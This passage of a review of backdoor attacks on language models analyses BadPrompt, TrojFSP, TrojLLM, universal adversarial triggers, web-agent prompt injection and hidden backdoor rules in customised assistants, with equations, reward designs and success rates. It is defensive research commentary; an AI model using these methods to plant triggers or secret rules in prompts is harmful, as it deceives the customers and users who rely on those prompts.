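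The second stage is meant to choose the best of these triggers for each input. If *e_i* is the vector of trigger *i*, *e_j* is the vector of example *j* and *u* is a vector that training adjusts, the probability of choosing trigger *i* for example *j* is

α_i = exp( (e_i ⊕ e_j) · u ) / Σ_k exp( (e_k ⊕ e_j) · u )

Here ⊕ means joining two vectors end to end. A random draw from these probabilities would block gradient descent, so Cai and colleagues use a standard approximation called Gumbel-softmax. They add random noise to the log-probabilities, convert the results into weights and train on the weighted average of all the trigger vectors.

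As printed, however, the formula cannot adapt the trigger to the input. The first half of *u* multiplies the trigger's vector and the second half multiplies the example's vector, so each exponential is the product of a trigger factor and an example factor. The example factor is the same in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities depend only on the triggers. Unless the code contains a step that the formula omits, BadPrompt learns a single ranking of triggers for the whole task.

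### BadPrompt's results

The experiments used RoBERTa-large and two ways of training soft prompts, P-tuning and DART. The table gives the DART results, averaged over five training sets. Cai and colleagues searched for the number of poisoned examples that worked best. The TREC task involves sorting questions into six types. BadNet relabels examples that contain a rare word, and RIPPLES poisons a model's weights in a way meant to survive later training. LWS replaces words with synonyms, and EP changes the stored vector of one trigger word.

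| Attack | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 ASR | TREC clean accuracy | TREC ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | not reported | 87.1% | not reported |
| EP | 51.3% | 100% | 16.0% | 100% |
| LWS | 50.9% | 100% | 15.5% | 100% |
| RIPPLES | 62.8% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 99.2% |
| BadNet | 73.8% | 88.7% | 64.6% | 96.0% |
| BadPrompt | 92.0% | 97.1% | 85.5% | 89.4% |

BadPrompt needed four poisoned examples on SST-2 and lost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. With EP and LWS, the models assigned the target label to every input, which gives an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 50%, or about 17% on TREC.

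If the EP attack changes the vector of only one word, the model should process inputs without that word exactly as before, and clean accuracy should have stayed at 93.5%. The version in this experiment evidently changed more than that one vector, so the comparison probably makes EP look worse than it is.

Without the filter that removes candidates resembling non-target examples, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.2% on SST-2 and from 85.5% to 68.1% on TREC. The benefit of learning which trigger to use varied by dataset. Always using the top candidate gave almost the same ASR as the full method on SST-2 (97.0%), but on MR, another set of film reviews, it gave 72.0% compared with 98.2%. A single learned ranking and a separate choice for each input could explain the improvement on MR equally well.

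On MR and two other datasets, two poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 97%. With so few, much of the effect may come from the trigger words themselves. The researchers chose triggers that a clean model already associated with the target label, and adding "fascinating thriller" to a lukewarm review could well change a clean model's answer. They do not report the clean model's ASR on the same triggered inputs, so readers cannot tell how much the backdoor added.

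### Whether BadPrompt attacks only the prompt

Zheng and her co-authors object that BadPrompt changes the base model as well as the prompt, citing its first equation. That equation has the same two-part form as the objective of PPT, the attack by Du and colleagues, and in both, training changes only θ. In PPT, θ stands for the prompt alone, but Cai and colleagues state directly below their equation that BadPrompt's θ includes the parameters of both the prompt and the pre-trained language model.

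The objection is therefore correct, and the training method also supports it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced DART in *Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, and they write in the appendix that they "fine-tune over global parameters". Cai's group used DART's code for both kinds of prompt.

Cai and colleagues say that their provider uses only clean pre-trained models, but training then alters the weights, and the victim downloads the finished model. BadPrompt is a realistic threat to a customer who accepts a complete model or lets the provider run it. It does not show that a prompt could carry the backdoor into the customer's own copy of RoBERTa. Few-shot attacks seem fairly easy when the attacker can train the weights, as *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) also reports ASRs of nearly 100% in that setting.

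### TrojFSP's three changes to the training

TrojFSP, first circulated as *TrojFST* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), keeps the base model frozen and trains only part of the prompt. The attacker is a service provider who receives a small dataset and returns a prompt of 20 soft tokens. The trigger is a sentence structure, an idea Zheng's group took from Qi and colleagues (2021). A paraphrasing program rewrites the input to fit a chosen grammatical template, so the text contains no strange word that might attract attention.

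The first change deals with the imbalance. Let *m* be the number of examples per class, *n* the number of classes and α the share of each non-target class that the provider copies and poisons. The provider also multiplies the loss on the clean target-class examples by a factor β between 0 and 1. The target class then counts as *mβ* clean examples and *mα(n − 1)* poisoned ones. Setting this total equal to *m*, the size of every other class, gives

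β + α(n − 1) = 1

With two classes, the rule is β + α = 1. If both are one half and *m* is 16, the target class counts as eight clean and eight poisoned examples, compared with 16 examples in the other class. With the five grades of SST-5, if β is one half, α is one eighth, which gives two poisoned examples from each of the other four grades.

Splitting the examples equally (β = 1/2) worked best on SST-2, giving 77.5% clean accuracy and 99.3% ASR. At β = 1/8, these were 71.6% and 97.1%. Raising β to 3/4 barely improved clean accuracy (77.8%) but reduced ASR to 84.9%, since only four poisoned examples remained.

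The second change reduces overfitting by poisoning a single token. To find the best one, Zheng and colleagues multiply each token's vector *p_i* by a number γ_i and calculate how sensitive the loss on clean examples is to that number:

I_i = E over x of | ∂L_clean(x) / ∂γ_i |

The provider scores each of the 20 prompt tokens by how much the loss changes when the token is shrunk slightly. A token with a low score contributes little to the ordinary task. The provider hides the backdoor in the lowest-scoring token and leaves the other 19 unchanged, so training adjusts 1,024 numbers instead of 20,480.

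Poisoning more tokens greatly reduced clean accuracy but had almost no effect on the backdoor. Clean accuracy was 77.47% with one poisoned token, 75.15% with eight, 69.94% with 12 and 64.20% with all 20, while ASR stayed above 99%. One poisoned token was also enough for PPT when it had plenty of data. A backdoor this simple apparently needs very few poisoned tokens, and adding more mainly lets training harm performance on the original task.

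The third change concerns attention weights, which determine how much information each position in the text draws from each of the others. Zheng and colleagues found that a simply trained poisoned prompt receives about the same attention whether or not the trigger is present. They want the model to ignore the poisoned token *p_τ* on ordinary inputs and attend to it strongly on triggered ones, so they add this loss:

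L_attn = Σ over clean x, h, l of ‖attn(x, p_τ)‖_∞ − Σ over non-target x, h, l of ‖attn(x + τ, p_τ)‖_∞

The model computes a set of attention weights for each head *h* in each layer *l*. The input with the trigger is *x* + τ, and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest weight in a set. Training lowers the loss by making the first sum small and the second large.

A penalty on the total attention would not work as well as one on the largest weight. Suppose four words give the poisoned token weights of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 in one case and 0.15 each in another. A penalty on the total would be lower in the first case (0.5 versus 0.6), even though one word there gets half its information from the poisoned token. With a penalty on the largest weight, the second case would have the lower penalty (0.15 versus 0.5).

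The complete training loss is L + λ₁ · L_attn, where L is the balanced loss from the first step and λ₁ sets the weight of the attention term. A λ₁ of 1 gave the best overall result, but 1.5 and 2 were nearly as good.

### What each change contributed

The next table adds the changes one at a time, on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 78.1% | not reported |
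| Imbalanced data, all 20 tokens poisoned | 56.5% | 94.1% |
| Balanced classes | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Balanced classes, one token poisoned | 75.1% | 93.5% |
| Balanced classes, one token poisoned, attention loss | 77.5% | 99.3% |

Balancing improved clean accuracy by 11.8 points but cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 12.7 points. ASR may have fallen because part of it originally came from a general bias towards the target label, which balancing reduces. Poisoning only one token improved both scores, and so did the attention loss.

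The full method was also tested on T5-base and GPT-J, an open text-generating model with 6 billion parameters. Across three models and five datasets, ASR ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy was 0.4 to 3.1 points lower than with a clean prompt. GPT-J usually lost the most. Clean accuracy typically varied by 1.3 to 4.3 points between runs anyway, so a customer could hardly notice the loss.

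ASR on SST-2 fell to 79.8% with only eight examples per class. It reached 99.86% with 128 examples per class, and the loss in clean accuracy shrank to 0.01 points.

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the clean prompt was poor. Zhang and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large gets 83.6% of SST-2 right with the hand-written words "It was" and no training. Zheng's clean prompt reached 78.1% after tuning on 16 examples per class, and only 82.13% with 128, so a customer would have done better without the service. The backdoor lowered this prompt's accuracy by 0.6 points, but that does not establish that a good prompt would lose as little.

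The ASR also lacks a baseline. The clean prompt misclassifies about 22% of ordinary sentences, and rewriting a sentence can make it harder to classify. When Shen and colleagues re-tested existing attacks, a clean BERT model trained on far more data gave the attacker's answer to about a quarter of the inputs with a sentence-structure trigger. But even if the baseline were 30%, the backdoor would account for nearly 70 points of the ASR.

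### Comparing the attacks in one few-shot setting

Zheng and colleagues also ran earlier attacks on RoBERTa-large with a frozen base model and 16 examples per class. In the BToP attack, Xu and colleagues planted triggers in the base model, and the later Notable attack also alters the base model.

| Attack | What it was designed to change | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 ASR | SST-5 clean accuracy | SST-5 ASR |
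|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | Base model | 68.1% | 85.0% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Notable | Base model | 69.8% | 89.1% | 28.5% | 65.9% |
| BadPrompt | Base model and prompt | 68.0% | 86.1% | 26.3% | 86.8% |
| PPT | Prompt | 70.5% | 90.1% | 27.9% | 92.1% |
| PromptAttack | Prompt | 72.8% | 50.8% | 30.7% | 52.9% |
| TrojFSP | One prompt token | 77.5% | 99.3% | 32.6% | 98.3% |

This is not a fair test of the first three attacks' strength, because they were designed to change the model and freezing it prevents that. BToP consists entirely of such changes. In the BadPrompt paper's own experiments on SST-2, BadPrompt had a clean accuracy of 92.0% and an ASR of 97.1%. Cai and colleagues quote 88.9% and 99.9% for BToP, also with 16 examples per class for the customer's training. The three attacks' scores with a frozen model suggest that methods for poisoning weights do not transfer well to prompts.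 They do not show that a provider who can alter the weights would be better off with TrojFSP.

The PromptAttack row has a different problem, because the method Zheng and colleagues cite for it is not a backdoor. *PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses no trigger in the input. It searches for five template words that make the model wrong as often as possible across all inputs. These words cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy on SST-2 from 89.79% to 33.02%, a drop any customer would notice.

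Zheng's group report the result as an ASR of 56.8% with 100 examples per class. That figure is the drop in accuracy, 56.77 points, that Shi and colleagues obtained with 24,000 training examples. With 100 per class, the drop was 27.75 points. A clean accuracy of 72.8% would also be strange for a method designed to destroy accuracy. An earlier passage in *TrojFST* cites a different paper, by Dong and colleagues, under the same name, so the row may refer to that attack.

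PPT is the best comparison because it also leaves the base model frozen. TrojFSP's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 7.0 points higher than PPT's, and its ASR was 9.2 points higher. But PPT was designed for thousands of examples, whereas Zheng's group chose TrojFSP's balance, number of poisoned tokens and attention weight for 16 examples per class. Tuning PPT for so few examples might narrow the gap. The group's simplest attack is almost the same as PPT, since both train the whole prompt on a mixture of clean and relabelled examples, yet its clean accuracy was 14 points lower. Details such as the number of poisoned examples can therefore matter more than the choice of attack.

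PPT's ASR is also surprisingly high for so little data. In the experiments by Du and colleagues on the full SST-2 dataset, about 60 poisoned examples gave an ASR below 20%. With PPT, the provider had only 16 negative reviews to copy, and ASR was 90.1%. The two experiments used different sizes of RoBERTa, and a bias towards the target label may have raised PPT's ASR. Even so, success does not seem to depend only on the number of poisoned examples when the attacker trains just a prompt, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5. A few poisoned examples may be enough if there are also few clean ones to counteract them.

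## Experiments through a query-only API: searching for universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues used a model's gradients to search for universal triggers. Someone who uses a model through an API can't do this, because computing gradients requires the model's weights and the API returns only outputs. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *TrojPrompt* that such a user can still find a trigger by trial and error, along with a poisoned prompt that strengthens it. They later renamed the attack TrojLLM.

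The attacker has 16 labelled examples per class, sends text to the API and gets back a probability for each label. The prompt must be a hard prompt, since the API accepts words but not vectors. This leaves the attacker less room to hide anything, but it also lets anyone copy the prompt from a prompt-sharing site and use it with a hosted model.

### Why a single search fails

The attacker wants a prompt *p* and a trigger τ that together maximise

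Σ over D_clean of R( f(p, x), y ) + Σ over D_poison of R( f(p, x ⊕ τ), y_b )

Here *f(p, x)* is the API's output for the input *x* with the prompt *p*, *y* is the correct label and *y_b* is the target label. The reward R is high when the output matches the label. This is the same two-part objective as in PPT, except that the search now includes the trigger and the prompt must consist of vocabulary tokens.

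Trying every combination of prompt and trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token prompt and a one-token trigger can be combined in 125 trillion ways, and each combination would have to be tested on several examples. Xue's group therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program proposes candidates, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well.

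Searching for the prompt and the trigger at the same time gave poor results on both clean accuracy (76.1%) and attack success rate (ASR, 52.9%) on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. The two goals conflict because a change to the prompt that makes the trigger more effective often lowers clean accuracy. A trigger's score also depends on the prompt it was tested with, so a trigger that looked good early in the search may be useless a few steps later.

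Even the 52.9% may overstate the attack's success. The formula for TrojLLM's trigger search sums rewards over all examples, including those that already belong to the target class. If the researchers calculated ASR the same way, a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on a task with two equally common classes and 25% on a task with four. On AG's News, a task of sorting news reports into four topics, the joint search had an ASR of 27.4%, so its triggers may have had almost no effect.

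Xue and colleagues also tried fixing a rare trigger, such as "cf", and searching only for the prompt. This gave an ASR of 98.1% on SST-2, but clean accuracy was 47.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Clean accuracy on AG's News was 26.1%. The search had evidently found prompts that produce the target label for nearly every input, with or without the trigger. PPT made a soft prompt respond to "cf" by using gradients to adjust thousands of numbers, but a search over a few words without gradients could not do the same.

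### Stage one: an accurate prompt

TrojLLM avoids the conflict by splitting the search into three stages. In the first, the attacker looks for a short prompt, called the prompt seed, that performs the task well, just as an honest provider would. The method comes from *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to tune hard prompts for models available only through an API.

The policy network, the program that proposes prompts, is built on distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters that can run on the attacker's own computer. The attacker freezes distilGPT-2 and inserts a small trainable network just before the step that turns the model's internal vector into word probabilities. The inserted network has one hidden layer of 2,048 units and about 3 million trainable parameters.

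To generate a prompt, the small policy network computes a probability for every possible first token and samples one accordingly. It then computes new probabilities given that token and samples the second. The attacker attaches the complete prompt to the training examples, sends them to the API and calculates a reward from the answers. Training adjusts the policy network to make high-reward token choices more likely, which requires gradients only from the attacker's own network. After training, the attacker takes the most likely token at each position and can discard the network, because the resulting prompt is plain text.

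The reward is based on a margin, the probability of the wanted label minus the highest probability of any other label:

R(x, y) = η · [ P(y) − max over c ≠ y of P(c) ]

The multiplier η is 200 if the margin is positive and 180 if it is not. Suppose a business report from AG's News gets the probabilities 0.50 for business, 0.30 for sports, 0.15 for world news and 0.05 for technology. The margin for the correct label is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so the reward is 200 × 0.20 = 40.

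Deng and colleagues anticipated that if the reward is simply the probability of the correct label, the search may settle on an adversarial prompt that gives one class a very high probability whatever the input. To prevent this, they use a larger multiplier for correct answers, which adds a large bonus for getting an example right. TrojLLM's multipliers of 180 and 200 make this bonus small, so its reward is close to the plain margin.

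They also found that raw rewards made training unstable, because some inputs score well with almost any prompt. In experiments on rewriting text, they tested a batch of prompts on each input and measured how far each prompt's reward was above or below the average for that input. Without this correction, training often collapsed.

### Stage two: a trigger for the fixed prompt

The attacker now keeps the prompt seed *s* fixed and trains a second policy network to propose triggers:

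maximise over θ_τ: Σ over x of R( f(s, x ⊕ τ), y_b ), with τ drawn from the policy network

θ_τ stands for the trainable numbers in this network. The reward formula is the same as before, but the wanted label is now the target label. If the target is "sports" and the business report gets the same four probabilities with a candidate trigger attached, the margin is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 and the reward is −36. A better trigger would push "sports" above "business" in this report and in all the others.

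This stage is a search for a short string that makes the model favour one class for every input, which is what Deng's group were trying to prevent. The search can't reduce clean accuracy, because the prompt doesn't change and ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. It also doesn't plant a backdoor, so any ASR the trigger has at this point comes from a weakness that the base model and the unpoisoned prompt already had.

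### Stage three: progressive prompt poisoning

In the last stage, the attacker makes the trigger work better by adding new tokens after the seed prompt while keeping every seed token. Xue and colleagues also tried searching for a new prompt with the trigger held fixed, but both ASR and clean accuracy fell substantially, because replacing even one word of a hard prompt can change the model's behaviour a great deal. The policy network for this stage starts from the trained weights of the first policy network, so it doesn't have to learn the task from scratch.

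The reward adds two margins, one for the correct label on a clean input and one for the target label on a triggered input, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. A prompt with a clean margin of −0.2 and a triggered margin of 0.8 has a total of 0.6 and receives a reward of 120, even though the model misclassifies the clean example. Keeping the seed makes this less likely, since most clean answers are right from the start. In the main experiments, the seed had two tokens and the attacker added two more.

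The table shows the results for RoBERTa-large. The triggers were one token long on SST-2 and three on AG's News.

| Search | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 ASR | AG's News clean accuracy | AG's News ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trigger together | 76.1% | 52.9% | 58.3% | 27.4% |
| Prompt only, with a fixed rare trigger | 47.3% | 98.1% | 26.1% | 93.9% |
| Prompt seed, then trigger | 91.9% | 93.7% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
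| Prompt seed, then trigger, then added tokens | 93.7% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 98.6% |

Poisoning the prompt improved its clean accuracy on both tasks, probably in part because the poisoned prompt has four tokens and the seed only two. In Deng's experiments with RoBERTa-large, lengthening clean prompts from two tokens to five raised accuracy from 90.3% to 92.5% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 80.2% on AG's News. A clean prompt of the same length would have been a fairer comparison, but the poisoned prompts do at least as well as Deng's five-token prompts on these two tasks, so any loss of accuracy from poisoning must be small.

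This makes TrojLLM's result more relevant to customers than TrojFSP's, whose soft prompt performed worse than a hand-written one. Deng's group report 73.8% on SST-2 for ordinary soft-prompt tuning with 16 examples per class and 82.8% for a hand-written prompt. A customer with so few examples would have good reason to want the kind of prompt that TrojLLM poisons.

Strange wording wouldn't give the backdoored prompt away either. Deng and colleagues found that honest prompts from their search were mostly gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for changing the sentiment of a sentence. Performance dropped sharply when they restricted the search to fluent prompts, so customers who want optimised hard prompts have to accept nonsense.

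### When the API returns only a label

Calculating the margin requires probabilities, but many services return only an answer. Xue and colleagues base all their rewards on probabilities, so an attacker would have to adapt their method to these services. The reward could then depend only on whether each answer is the one the attacker wants. For example, if the attacker assigns the returned label a probability of 1 and all others 0, the margin is always 1 or −1, and the reward is always 200 or −180.

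When the API returns only labels, the search loses most of its guidance. For example, one candidate trigger might raise the probability of "positive" on a negative review from 0.10 to 0.15, while another raises it to 0.48. With probabilities, the margins are −0.70 and −0.04 and the rewards are −126 and −7.2, which steers the policy network toward the second trigger because it nearly flips the answer. With labels alone, both triggers get −180. Their rewards differ only on examples where one trigger flips the answer and the other doesn't, and a set of 32 examples may contain few of those. An attacker would probably need more queries or more examples to find equally good triggers.

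### How much of the attack is a planted backdoor

TrojLLM's final scores look like those of other backdoor attacks. With one-token triggers on SST-2, ASR was between 95.7% and 99.95% on six models, including BERT-large, DeBERTa-large and three sizes of GPT-2. But in the stage-by-stage results for RoBERTa-large, the trigger had an ASR of 93.7% with the clean prompt, and poisoning the prompt added only three points.

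The triggers may explain why. Those for SST-2 include "enhances" and "Thank", which are positive words, and "Join" and "Subscribe", which sound like advertising. If the target label was "positive", as these words suggest, the triggers work partly because adding a favourable word makes a review look more favourable. To avoid this problem, Wallace and colleagues used a list of sentiment words to exclude what they called degenerate triggers, such as adding "amazing" to a negative review. TrojLLM's reward has no such restriction. An attacker has no reason to want one, but it would have made the experiment more informative.

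Other tasks can show whether sentiment words explain the whole effect. Positive words should be of no special use in Subj, which involves separating subjective sentences from objective ones, or in AG's News, which involves classifying news by topic. MR contains film reviews, and CR contains product reviews. The next table compares the trigger's ASR under the clean prompt and the poisoned one.

| Task | RoBERTa-large, clean prompt | RoBERTa-large, poisoned prompt | GPT-2-large, clean prompt | GPT-2-large, poisoned prompt |
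|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.7% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| MR | 86.7% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| CR | 90.1% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| Subj | 94.3% | 98.0% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 96.9% |

Triggers worked about as well on Subj and AG's News as on the review tasks, so sentiment words don't fully explain their success. Some of these triggers may still carry meaning, since a few words about football could make any article look like sports news. Whether or not they do, the weakness existed before the attacker changed the prompt.

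Earlier and later experiments without poisoning support this reading. Wallace's group also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model classify 99.43% of the pairs where it did follow as contradictions. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports a similar drop in accuracy for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. A five-token trigger reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a different one reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 10%. Those researchers used gradients, but their results confirm that an ASR above 90% does not require a backdoor.

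Across the ten combinations in the table, poisoning the prompt raised the ASR by 1.7 to 8.5 points, with an average of 4.1. There was little room for a larger increase because the trigger already worked on most inputs without poisoning, but poisoning eliminated between 35% and 76% of the remaining failures. The true gain may be larger if the test included inputs that already belonged to the target class. For example, if half the SST-2 test sentences were positive and stayed positive when the trigger was added, an overall ASR of 93.7% would mean that about 87% of the negative sentences flipped, and 96.7% would mean about 93%. Poisoning would then have added six points instead of three.

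Short triggers on AG's News leave more room for the prompt to make a difference. The following results are for RoBERTa-large.

| Trigger length | ASR, clean prompt | ASR, one added token | ASR, two added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40.79% | 46.92% | 61.29% |
| 2 tokens | 70.33% | 76.80% | 94.43% |
| 3 tokens | 94.17% | 96.18% | 98.58% |
| 4 tokens | 97.31% | 98.01% | 98.83% |

With a two-token trigger, the two added tokens raised ASR by 24.1 points, while clean accuracy stayed at about 81%. This ASR was almost the same as that of a three-token trigger with a clean prompt, so the added tokens let the attacker shorten the trigger by one token, which makes it a little easier to hide. Triggers of three or more tokens worked almost as well without the added tokens.

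Xue and colleagues attribute the longer triggers on AG's News to its longer texts, which average 38 words compared with 19 on SST-2. The number of classes may also matter, because the trigger has to make the target label more likely than three alternatives on AG's News but only one on a two-class task.

In one experiment, the trigger had almost no effect unless the prompt was poisoned. The researchers used GPT-2-xl to rewrite sentences from a collection that pairs lines from Shakespeare's plays with modern versions. The attacker wanted the trigger to spoil the style of the output but leave its meaning and fluency intact. With the clean prompt, the trigger lowered the average style score on 1,400 test inputs from 67.2 to 66.8. With the poisoned prompt, it lowered the score from 65.5 to 32.5. Content-preservation scores changed by about half a point with either prompt.

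The contrast with classification is surprising because stage two is supposed to find a trigger that already works with the clean prompt. Perhaps the search failed on this harder task, and the added tokens had to create the response from scratch. If so, a poisoned hard prompt can carry a real backdoor, and the classification results understate what poisoning can do because the triggers there were already so strong without it.

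A control experiment could have helped settle this, if the researchers had extended the seed with two tokens chosen only for accuracy and measured the ASR of the same trigger. Changing a prompt can strengthen or weaken a trigger by accident, and the comparison with the two-token seed doesn't separate this effect from deliberate planting.

A customer who replaced TrojLLM's poisoned SST-2 prompt with the seed would still face a trigger that works 93.7% of the time. Switching to an unrelated clean prompt might help more, because the trigger was tuned to the seed and Xue's group found that triggers work less well when the prompt changes. The group also proposes a test that detects poisoned prompts by removing tokens, but removing the added tokens would still leave the weakness that the trigger exploits.

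### Transfer between models

An attacker who uploads a prompt doesn't know which model each downloader will use. A hard prompt can be tried on any model, unlike a soft prompt, which is tied to one model's internal vectors. TrojLLM's prompts and triggers transferred well between models of the same period, and better from small models to large ones than from large to small. The prompt and trigger found on RoBERTa-base had an ASR of 98.34% on that model and 98.71% on RoBERTa-large. For those found on RoBERTa-large, ASR dropped from 96.65% to 91.9% on a smaller, distilled version of RoBERTa. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern.

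Deng's benign prompts had behaved similarly. On SST-2, a two-token prompt trained on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large, whereas one trained on RoBERTa-large scored 90.7% on that model but 76.8% on the distilled version. Deng and colleagues suggest that large models contain most of the structures that a prompt activates in small ones, but not the reverse. This helps an attacker, because a search on a small model takes little compute and can run on the attacker's own computer, where no API provider would notice thousands of similar queries.

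Later work on chat models found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used gradients to find 20-token strings meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, and tried them on 13 open models. Like Shen and colleagues, they measured the difference in success with and without the trigger, because a model may answer some harmful requests without it.

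How well the triggers worked depended heavily on how developers had trained the model to refuse. Some models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, which is called preference optimisation, and others only on example answers. On average, triggers optimised on other models had no effect on three preference-optimised models, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Triggers also did not transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Three triggers that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Models trained only on example answers were much easier to attack, and triggers found on them usually worked for new kinds of harmful requests too.

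These results are compatible with TrojLLM's because the tasks are very different. Developers train chat models specifically to resist harmful requests, and a successful attack has to overcome that training. Nobody had trained RoBERTa to resist a stray word in a film review, and the attacker only had to make one label word more likely than another. Still, the results show that transfer between RoBERTa and GPT-2 poorly predicts results on a modern chat model, and that size alone does not make a model an easy target.

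### Later work on universal triggers

In *TrojPrompt*, Xue and colleagues attacked nine models, the largest of which was GPT-2-xl, with 1.5 billion parameters. They acknowledge that tests on larger models would give a fuller picture of how well the attack works.

Since then, research on universal triggers has largely moved from flipping labels to controlling whole answers. In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) look for a trigger that makes a model repeat any text the attacker chooses, whatever instructions surround it. TrojLLM's trigger is tuned to one prompt and leads to one fixed label, whereas theirs has two fixed parts, and the attacker places the desired output between them. An attacker can then reuse the same trigger for many purposes without technical skill or knowledge of the application's system prompt.

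To make the trigger independent of its context, Liang and colleagues take thousands of ordinary conversations, split the user's message at a random point and insert the attack text there. They pair each conversation with a false output, which may be a wrong answer, an irrelevant answer in the right format or the answer from another conversation. They then search for a single trigger that makes the model produce the paired false output across the whole collection. The search uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, so the attacker needs the model's weights. They trained separate triggers for two open models, Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. A catalogue entry by the security company Promptfoo, *Universal LLM Output Control*, lists ten evaluated models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families but no independent reproduction.

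Others have applied the idea to AI agents. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a search for one trigger that works on many web pages. It minimises

− Σ over i of log P( target action | page before_i, trigger, page after_i )

Each page has a place where an attacker could insert text, and the search is for a single string that makes the agent's target action likely on all the pages. *SEAL* (2026), which attacks agents that use software tools, instead starts by optimising a separate trigger for each context. Then, for each position in turn, it picks the token from those triggers that works best across all contexts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) returns to sentiment analysis and Wallace's original objective to look for triggers that read naturally.

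None of these later attacks poisons a prompt, so they extend TrojLLM's second stage but not its third. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full attack on models from 2025 or 2026. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* describes the closest successor that needs only queries, INSEC, which attacks code-completion tools. INSEC starts from carefully designed strings, improves them through repeated queries and inserts the result into the programmer's code as a short comment. This significantly increased the rate at which commercial services, including GitHub Copilot, suggested insecure code. The tests covered 16 types of security flaw in five programming languages. Like TrojLLM's triggers before poisoning, INSEC exploits a weakness already in the model.

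## Experiments with backdoors written into readable prompts

Chat models follow instructions and pick up patterns from the examples in their prompts. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in plain English, without training anything or searching for strange tokens. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) gives a general definition of such attacks. If f(s, x) is a model's answer to the user's input *x* under the system prompt *s*, a poisoned prompt *s_p* differs from the honest prompt *s_t* in that

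f(s_p, x) ≠ f(s_t, x) for every x in some set X

This is too broad to define a backdoor, because it also covers an edit that improves every answer. A backdoor must produce the answers the attacker wants for inputs in X and leave other answers mostly unchanged. Published attacks differ mainly in what places an input in X, which may be a word, a sentence structure, a topic, a writing style or a single question.

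### Extra rules in customised assistants

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, studied assistants such as OpenAI's GPTs, which a provider creates by writing instructions for an existing model. The provider cannot change the model, and customers who connect the assistant to their own software cannot see the instructions. A dishonest provider adds one rule to the instructions, so that the full prompt describes the task, states the rule, shows four correctly labelled examples and ends with the text to classify.

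The simplest rule is to give the target label to any text that contains "cf". A less conspicuous rule depends on sentence structure. The attacker uses a paraphrasing program to turn a text into a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and instructs the model to look for an opening word such as "when" or "if". The researchers named the opening word instead of the grammatical template to help the model recognise the trigger.

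A rule triggered by the input's meaning works without changing the input. For example, the rule may be to label all world news "negative" in a sentiment classification task, whatever its tone. The model must identify the topic to apply the rule, so the prompt has it do that before classifying the sentiment.

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over the labels and topics that Zhang and colleagues tried. The DBPedia task is to sort descriptions into 14 categories, such as villages, plants and films.

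| Model | Word, DBPedia | Sentence structure, DBPedia | Meaning, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74.0% | 47.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 86.9% | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.9% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99.2% | 96.0% | 93.3% |

Zhang and colleagues appear to count triggered inputs that already belong to the target class, so an attack with no effect would score about 7% on DBPedia and about 50% in the last column, where the answer is either "positive" or "negative". This makes some of their two-way results weaker than they look. When ordinary text messages were the trigger in a collection of messages and spam, GPT-4's ASR was only 58.5% for one target label and 69.0% for the other. The researchers suggest that the models could not reliably tell ordinary messages from spam, which would have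 kept them from applying the backdoor rule consistently.

The word rule rarely reduced clean accuracy by much. GPT-4 lost at most 3.3 percentage points on any of the five datasets. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell further, from 91.9% to 84.5% on SST-2 with one target label and from 84.3% to 75.4% when sorting product reviews.

Experiments on longer outputs give clearer evidence, because prompts without the backdoor never produced the attacker's answer. Whenever "cf" appeared, the rule made the model output a refusal in translation and summarisation tasks and a fixed number in mathematics tasks.

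| Task | Three open models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 99.5–100% | 100% |
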